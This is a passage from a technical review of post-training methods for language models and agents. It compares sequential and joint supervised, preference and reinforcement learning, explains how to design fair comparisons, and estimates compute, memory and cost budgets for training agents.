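SRFT outscored the corrected sequence on other subjects, 62.5 to 59.9. The difference was largest on GPQA, where supervised training alone scored 24.6, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6, still below SRFT's published score of 46.4. A long supervised stage on one subject may therefore hurt performance on others, and reinforcement learning may only partly repair the damage.

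Limozin and colleagues did not re-run SRFT, Prefix-RFT or HPT. On Llama, the published scores for those three methods come from runs with a simpler prompt, which makes the 22-point gap less exact. Their run of LUFFY scored 3.8 points below the published figure in mathematics, so a difference in setup may have put it at a disadvantage, although the published score is also well below 57.0. They also could not confirm that the bugs affected the baselines for ReLIFT and HPT, because the full supervised settings for those methods are unpublished.

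The most important gap in these comparisons is that none started a mixed method from a well-trained supervised model. The mixed methods all began from the base model because their developers presented them as replacements for the two-stage sequence. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixing might still help after a good warm-up. Their results are therefore evidence against skipping the warm-up, but not against continuing to use demonstrations after it.

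### When the first stage is distillation

A related dispute concerns on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. As in behaviour cloning, the student imitates a stronger model, but here it is trained on histories it produced itself.

*Sequential Beats Joint* (September 2026) found that distilling first and then switching to reinforcement learning worked better than optimising both together. It attributes the advantage to coverage, because distillation increases the number of problems the student can solve and so gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) also presents on-policy distillation as a way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

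*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested whether distillation enables a student model to solve new problems. It compared a student before and after distillation on competition mathematics, with up to 256 answers per problem and two teachers. The distilled student was clearly more accurate on a single attempt, but showed no sign of being able to solve problems the original student never solved.

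These findings can be compatible if coverage means how *often* the student succeeds, not whether it ever does. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem counts as solvable before distillation. But few of GRPO's groups for that problem would contain both a success and a failure. If distillation raises the success rate to 30%, most of them would. The set of solvable problems stays the same, but far more groups provide a training signal for reinforcement learning.

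Joint training may also fail because one signal outweighs the other. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) gave distillation and reinforcement learning equal weight in one update. The combined run behaved almost like distillation alone, levelling off after about 60 steps and finishing within two points of it. The suggested cause is that the teacher pushes the model in a similar direction in every batch, while reward gradients vary and partly cancel. For example, a hundred updates of size 1 in the same direction add up to 100, but with random signs they typically add up to about 10 in either direction.

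Supervised gradients from a fixed set of demonstrations may dominate in the same way. If they do, measuring and adjusting the balance, or gradually reducing the teacher's influence, may be enough without separating the stages. In the same experiments, giving reinforcement learning more weight helped the model use the reward more, until the weight was so large that distillation had too little influence.

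### Whether the two sides conflict

Both sides agree that the second stage pulls the model away from what it learned in the first. After supervised training, Limozin and colleagues' Qwen model wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer, in the wordy style of DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning cut this to about 3,700 and raised the average mathematics score from 52.2 to 57.0. The model's loss on the original demonstrations very likely rose, as Niu and colleagues would predict, but the developer wanted correct answers rather than a close imitation of DeepSeek-R1.

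Fernando and colleagues wanted their model to keep both the harmless, helpful conversation it learned from preference data and the instruction following it learned from supervised data. In that case, a higher supervised loss can mean that the model has become worse at following instructions. For an agent with a single goal, the demonstrations are mainly a way to reach a higher success rate, so forgetting them matters only if it lowers that rate or damages another skill the agent needs.

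The two kinds of data also conflict less when they reflect the same goal. If the demonstration in the one-parameter example favoured the opposite direction, DPO and supervised training would both push $\theta$ down, and sequential training would work well. Successful expert trajectories and a reward for success usually agree, but an expert may take a slow route that a speed bonus penalises. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their own datasets and found some similar prompts with very different answers, but they describe this evidence as inconclusive.

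Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that makes a behaviour reachable from training that reshapes how the model uses behaviours it can already reach. A warm-up mostly does the former and reinforcement learning often does the latter, which favours the usual order when the base model is weak. If the second stage erases a behaviour the agent still needs, continuing to train on some demonstrations makes sense.

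### From mathematics to agents

The main argument for training in sequence should also apply to multi-turn agents, and may be stronger there. Under the mixed methods, Llama rarely received any reward. An untrained agent often has the same problem because it must get several actions right in a row. On WorkArena's training tasks, for example, GRPO improved the web agent only after a warm-up.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. Limozin and colleagues had 46,000 verified demonstrations, while some agent developers have only a few hundred, which may not give as strong a warm-up. The 50-step result also depends on a model that already solved more than 80% of its training problems. The web agent solved 28% of its WorkArena tasks after supervised training, so it would probably need more reinforcement learning.

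Forgetting is also more harmful for agents than for mathematics models, which can safely change the style of their answers. An agent needs particular commands, tools and safety checks that may rarely affect the training reward. If a demonstrated skill earns no reward during reinforcement learning, the agent may lose it. Keeping a small supervised loss on that skill might be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the average success rate.

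Both bugs could have affected agent studies too, because agent developers use the same frameworks. Trajectory lengths vary widely, which makes the averaging error worse. If one mini-batch has 300 of the agent's tokens and another has 6,000, each token in the first gets 20 times the weight. This would favour short trajectories and could make an agent look less capable on long tasks.

The closest comparisons on agents do not establish whether one order is better. PACT's lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning could shrink with a better warm-up. SRFT's baseline lost an average of 5.5 points with a lower learning rate and a larger batch, which shows how much the warm-up can matter. OPTIMA's alternating runs did best on most tasks with its main model, but not with a smaller one.

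### What developers of released models do

Released agent models commonly start with supervised training and then use reinforcement learning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes supervised training on filtered trajectories that interleave reasoning with actions and observations, covering chat, reasoning, code and office work, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. *MiroThinker* adds DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

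MiniMax's developers kept supervised training as a separate first stage, but they mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks within each reinforcement learning stage because training on one domain after another had eroded earlier gains. They put more weight on reasoning and general tasks at first and shifted towards coding and agent tasks later.

According to Niu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers ran both supervised training and reinforcement learning twice, so the training alternated between them in long stages instead of switching every few updates.

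These choices show that the usual order works at scale, but not that it is the best. Developers rarely publish a joint run of the same size for comparison. They may also prefer separate stages because they can check the supervised model before running rollouts, reuse it for several reinforcement learning runs, and find faults more easily when only one kind of training is active.

### A fair comparison

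A fair test on agents would start from one base model and use the same tasks, demonstrations, environment and reward throughout. It needs at least these runs:

| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT only | How much imitation achieves |
| RL only | Whether demonstrations are needed |
| SFT, then RL | The usual sequence |
| Joint or alternating training from the base model | Whether mixing can replace the warm-up |
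| SFT, then joint or alternating training | Whether mixing adds anything after the warm-up |

The mathematics comparisons omit only the last run. It should start from the same supervised checkpoint as the usual sequence, so that only the second stage differs. The same design works for DPO if DPO replaces RL and every run that uses preference pairs uses the same ones.

The developer should first check that the supervised training works. One test is to compute the gradient for a small batch in one pass and again with the batch split into micro-batches. The two results should agree almost exactly. Repeating a short run in a second framework, as Limozin and colleagues did, can catch errors common to both gradient computations. The developer should then properly tune the supervised learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, because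 a new method will look better if its inventors tune it for weeks but copy the baseline's settings from another paper.

All runs should have the same compute budget, which should cover supervised training, unsuccessful rollouts and any extra reference or value models. If every run except RL alone uses the teacher's demonstrations, the developer should report the compute used to generate them separately and also add it to the total for each run that uses them. Matching the number of training steps is not enough, because a step with eight rollouts uses far more compute than a supervised step. Plotting success against compute helps, since one method may do better with a small budget and another with a large one. For agents, the developer should also report environment time, which a count of arithmetic operations does not include.

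Each method needs several seeds, and each seed should rerun the whole sequence, including the warm-up. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, the difference between two methods with $n$ seeds each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. In Limozin and colleagues' corrected mathematics runs, $s$ was about 0.3 points, so three seeds were plenty to establish a 3.8-point lead. Hsu and colleagues' larger diagnostic agent had an $s$ of 2.4 points. With that much variation, three seeds give a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to establish a 3-point lead. Eight seeds reduce it to 1.2 points.

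The developer should choose checkpoints and settings on validation tasks and keep the test tasks for the end. The test set should include new versions of familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks in the same environment and, if possible, tasks in a different environment. To address the theoretical dispute directly, the developer could also measure supervised loss on unseen expert trajectories, which shows how far the agent has moved from the demonstrator, and success at skills that the demonstrations teach but the reward ignores. If the loss rises but the agent keeps those skills, the forgetting is harmless. If the agent loses them in the sequential run but keeps them when training continues to include demonstrations, that is a good reason to mix the two kinds of training.

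## Estimating the compute and data budget

The arithmetic in a training run is easy to estimate, but for agents it often explains only a small part of the cost. When a model with $N$ parameters reads or writes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total. Computing gradients takes about twice as much again. For $D$ tokens,

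$$C_{\text{generate or score}}\approx 2ND,\qquad C_{\text{train}}\approx 6ND$$

Observations count towards $D$ even though the loss masks them, because the model still processes them. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the number of active parameters, because the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

### A budget for an 8B agent

Suppose an agent with 8 billion parameters produces trajectories of 5,000 tokens, including observations. Its demonstrations come from a 70-billion-parameter teacher that succeeds half the time, so 2,000 demonstrations take 4,000 attempts.

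| Stage | Tokens | FLOPs per token | Total, in $10^{18}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: 4,000 attempts | 20 million | $2\times70$ billion | 2.8 |
| SFT: 2,000 demonstrations, 3 epochs | 30 million | $6\times8$ billion | 1.4 |
| DPO: 2,000 pairs, 3 epochs | 60 million | $(6+2)\times8$ billion | 3.8 |
| GRPO: 100 steps, 64 tasks, 8 rollouts each | 256 million | $(6+2)\times8$ billion | 16.4 |

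In the DPO row, the extra 2 is for scoring both trajectories with the reference model. Scoring them once and storing the results lowers the total to 3.2. Collecting one attempt per task for the losing trajectories adds only 0.16. In the GRPO row, the extra 2 is for generating the rollouts. A KL penalty adds another 4.1 for reference scoring, and PPO with a value model as large as the agent doubles the total to about 33. Training on each batch of rollouts twice, as Yang and colleagues did, would raise the GRPO total from 16 to 29.

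Generating the demonstrations takes more compute than training on them. At the Llama teacher's 36% success rate on WorkArena, the teacher's share rises to 3.9. Strict selection can raise it much further. Yang and colleagues describe four teacher attempts at each of 15,601 tasks, or about 62,400 attempts, of which their default warm-up used 412. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, their teacher, with 22 billion active parameters, used about $27\times10^{18}$ FLOPs.

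The estimate leaves out several things. One is the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, this adds about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B at 5,000 tokens and more than doubles the cost at 32,000. (As printed, that formula also counts about $24N$ FLOPs per training token and $6N$ per generated token, apparently because it includes the backward pass twice. Its exaFLOP totals are therefore not comparable with these, though its 11-to-6 saving from switching early should change little.)

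The estimate also assumes that the program caches the history between turns. With ten turns of 500 tokens and no cache, the agent processes 27,500 tokens per trajectory instead of 5,000. Turn-level training repeats text in the same way. The estimate leaves out evaluation and rollouts that are never used in an update. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 trajectories but used at most 33,600 in updates (240 in each of up to 140 iterations), so more than a third went unused.

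### What has to fit in memory

Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser typically needs 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy and Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2. For 8B models, this gives:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Agent | None | 128 GB |
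| DPO | Agent | Reference, unless its scores are stored | 128–144 GB |
| GRPO | Agent | Reference, if there is a KL penalty | 128–144 GB |
| PPO | Agent and value model | Reference, and perhaps a reward model | 272–288 GB |

Even SFT does not fit on one 80 GB GPU unless the developer trains small LoRA matrices or moves the optimiser to the CPU. The DeepSpeed bug occurred with the optimiser on the CPU. The table also excludes activations, the intermediate results that training stores for the backward pass.

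GRPO and PPO need more memory for rollouts. The generation program often holds its own 16 GB copy of the agent, plus a cache for each unfinished trajectory. For Llama 3.1 8B, that cache takes about 0.65 GB per 5,000-token trajectory, or 335 GB for 512 trajectories at once. Running fewer at a time saves memory but makes each step take longer.

The value model can be a few small networks instead of a language model. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that controls a robot by writing code. Their value model consists of five networks that read 36 features of the simulator, such as object positions and whether the gripper holds something. It takes almost no memory. Removing the credit it assigns to individual actions lowered success by 7.1 points. This approach requires a simulator that exposes its internal state during training.

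### Measured costs

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, list the H800 GPU at 989.5 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the SFT stage in the budget takes about one GPU-hour and the GRPO stage 11.5. Published runs take far longer per rollout:

| Run | Model | Rollouts | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in the worked budget | 8B | 51,200 | 11.5 (H800, estimated) | 0.8 |
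| Yang and colleagues, live websites | 4B | 54,000 | 300 (B200) | 20 |
| Fan and colleagues, simulated robot | 4B | 76,800 | 1,300 (H100) | 61 |
| Gao and colleagues, software repair, one step | 8B | 128 | 3.3 (H800) | 91 |

The last row assumes that Gao and colleagues' batch size of 128 counts trajectories. The GPUs differ, and the real trajectories were probably longer than 5,000 tokens. Two of the agents also process images, which can require a lot of compute. When Yang and colleagues kept two recent screenshots in the context instead of one, training compute rose from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours, but the agent didn't consistently improve.

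At 20 to 91 GPU-seconds per rollout, the GRPO stage in the worked budget would take roughly 280 to 1,300 GPU-hours. *Athanor* (2026) gives a median rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour across 41 cloud providers. At that price, the stage would cost about $1,000 to $4,500, compared with $40 under the FLOP estimate.

Much of the gap comes from generation, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Generating each token requires loading the model's weights and cache again, so memory speed limits the rate more than arithmetic does (*SortedRL*, 2026). Training accounts for three-quarters of the FLOPs in the GRPO estimate, but it took 23% of the time in the step Gao and colleagues measured, while generation took 54% and starting the environments 15%. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the time for an 8B software agent, even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

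GPUs also wait for the slowest trajectories. In the runs that *ROSE* (2026) measured, three-quarters of the trajectories finished within the first 30% of the rollout period, and the rest held up the whole batch. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, reports that letting each trajectory proceed independently of the others cut training from 10.2 to 8.3 hours on software tasks and from 13.4 to 8.4 hours on ALFWorld.

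SFT avoids most of these delays. Fan and colleagues' supervised stage took 120 GPU-hours and raised success on the robot tasks from 0% to 55.4%. Reinforcement learning took about eleven times as long and raised success to 73.8%. The 120 GPU-hours exclude the teacher's work, which was done mostly by GPT-6 Astra.

### Environments

The environment's share of the running time depends heavily on the task. In the simulated tool environments of *AutoForge* (2025), the language model took six times as long as the environment, and most of the environment's time was spent waiting for another language model that played the user. The environment takes longer than the model when an action starts a long computation. *IdleSpec* (2026) measured agents on machine learning engineering tasks, where running the tools took more than 12.5 times as long as the agent's reasoning. Those agents were not in training,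 but training rollouts on such tasks would involve the same waits.

Software agents fall somewhere in between. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of 150 commands on four kinds of infrastructure. Excluding the model's time, a trajectory took 23.4 seconds on the fastest and 42.5 on the slowest. For 51,200 rollouts, that is about 330 to 600 hours of worker time, spread over many cheap machines. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that infrastructure matters. Real agents may run slower commands, such as large test suites.

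Resetting environments can take longer than using them. When environments failed in Gao and colleagues' tests, the average step took 513 seconds instead of 366, and resets took up 78% of the rollout time. About one production step in ten had such failures, so at these rates they would add only about 4% to the time of a whole run, though they are a bigger problem for a developer with few spare machines.

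Larger agents need more GPUs and more environments. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports about 23,040 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a computer-use agent with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At Athanor's price, this would cost about $80,000. The run also had 2,000 virtual machines available for five days, or 240,000 machine-hours, which a GPU budget would not include.

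### Experts, judges and trial runs

Human demonstrations can easily cost more than all the computing. If a person needs ten minutes to record and check a trajectory, 2,000 trajectories take 333 hours of work, while training on them takes about one GPU-hour in the worked estimate. Generating trajectories with a teacher model is usually cheaper, but someone still has to write the tasks and a reliable check for success.

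When a language model judges the rollouts, each rollout adds to the cost. Yang and colleagues paid about $545 for 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, or 1.3 cents each. Their 300 GPU-hours would cost $1,047 at Athanor's price (probably more for B200s), so the judge increased the cost by up to about half. They then trained an 8B judge on 12,500 labelled rollouts. The labels would cost about $158 at the same price per call, and the agent trained with this judge performed almost identically to the one trained with GPT-4.1. Hosting a judge also takes up GPUs, however. Gao and colleagues reserved four of their 32 GPUs for a reward model and used only 7.4% of those four GPUs' capacity.

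Some tools may also charge per call. Zeng and colleagues trained for 80 steps, with 256 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 327,680 rollouts. At two searches per rollout, that would be about 655,000 queries. They cached every search result so that repeated queries were free.

Trial runs multiply all of these costs. Ten GRPO runs at the measured rates would cost about $10,000 to $45,000, and the statistical analysis in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* needed 1,370 configurations. AI agents can now run such searches, but the GPU time still costs money. In *Athanor*, 104 hours of post-training research by agents cost about $11,800, and the agents' own inference accounted for only 9% of that.

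### The cost of alternating and joint training

Adding a supervised term to DPO takes almost no extra compute, because DPO already computes the log-probability of the winning trajectory. IPR uses a lot of compute because of its step rewards. Suppose each of the 2,000 demonstrations has ten turns of 500 tokens. If the agent makes its own attempt and samples ten continuations for scoring at every turn, one round produces about 505 million tokens and uses $8.1\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, about twice as much as the DPO stage. Three rounds of sampling and trajectory-level DPO use $36\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, more than twice the GRPO estimate, excluding the step-level pairs. If the agent takes twice as many turns of the same size, sampling uses about four times as much compute, because there are twice as many starting points and each continuation is about twice as long.

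On WebShop, where trajectories are short, Xiong and colleagues' training times come to 8 GPU-hours for cloning, 20 for ETO and 42 for IPR, assuming each method used all eight of their A100s. They conclude that IPR improves performance by nearly 6% in less than three times ETO's training time. However, IPR's time covers only three rounds, after which it scored 68.2 to ETO's 67.4, a gain of about 1%. IPR reached the 6% gain in the fourth round, when it scored 71.3. If that round took as long as each of the others, IPR's total would be about 57 GPU-hours, still just under three times ETO's.

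Alternating training needs fresh attempts before each change of method. In the worked budget, generating eight attempts per task, running a supervised round, generating eight more attempts and running a DPO round takes $7.8\times10^{18}$ FLOPs in total. Alternating training can work without a teacher, as in OPTIMA, and it never needs more memory than DPO.

Mixing demonstrations into GRPO changes the compute only slightly if a demonstration replaces a rollout, as in LUFFY. The GRPO run in the worked example would then use $15.9\times10^{18}$ FLOPs instead of $16.4\times10^{18}$. PACT needs more compute because it puts an expert trajectory before each attempt on about 60% of the tasks. If that trajectory is as long as the attempt, the GRPO total rises by about 45%, not counting the compute PACT uses to rescore the attempts with the longer context.

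Training can also skip some of the data it generates. Fan and colleagues run episodes of up to 60 model calls, but use at most eight from each, chosen at random and reweighted, in the policy update. They also stop most episodes early once the value model predicts almost certain failure.

The table applies the worked assumptions to each combination. The totals include the teacher and the warm-up where a method uses them, but the methods may not perform equally well.

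| Combination | Required data | Main cost drivers | Total, in $10^{18}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then one round of DPO | Demonstrations and one scored attempt per task | Teacher attempts, reference scoring | 8 |
| SFT, then joint SFT and DPO on whole trajectories | The same | The same | 8 |
| GRPO with a demonstration in each group, no warm-up | Demonstrations for the training tasks, a reward and a live environment | Rollouts, idle GPUs, environments | 19 |
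| SFT, then GRPO | Demonstrations, tasks with a reward and a live environment | Rollouts, idle GPUs, environments | 21 |
| Alternating SFT and DPO, three cycles | Tasks with a reward; no expert | Fresh attempts for every round | 24 |
| SFT, then PPO | As for GRPO | As for GRPO, plus the value model | 37 |
| SFT, then three rounds of IPR | Demonstrations and an environment that can return to any turn | Continuations from every turn | 40, plus step-level pairs |
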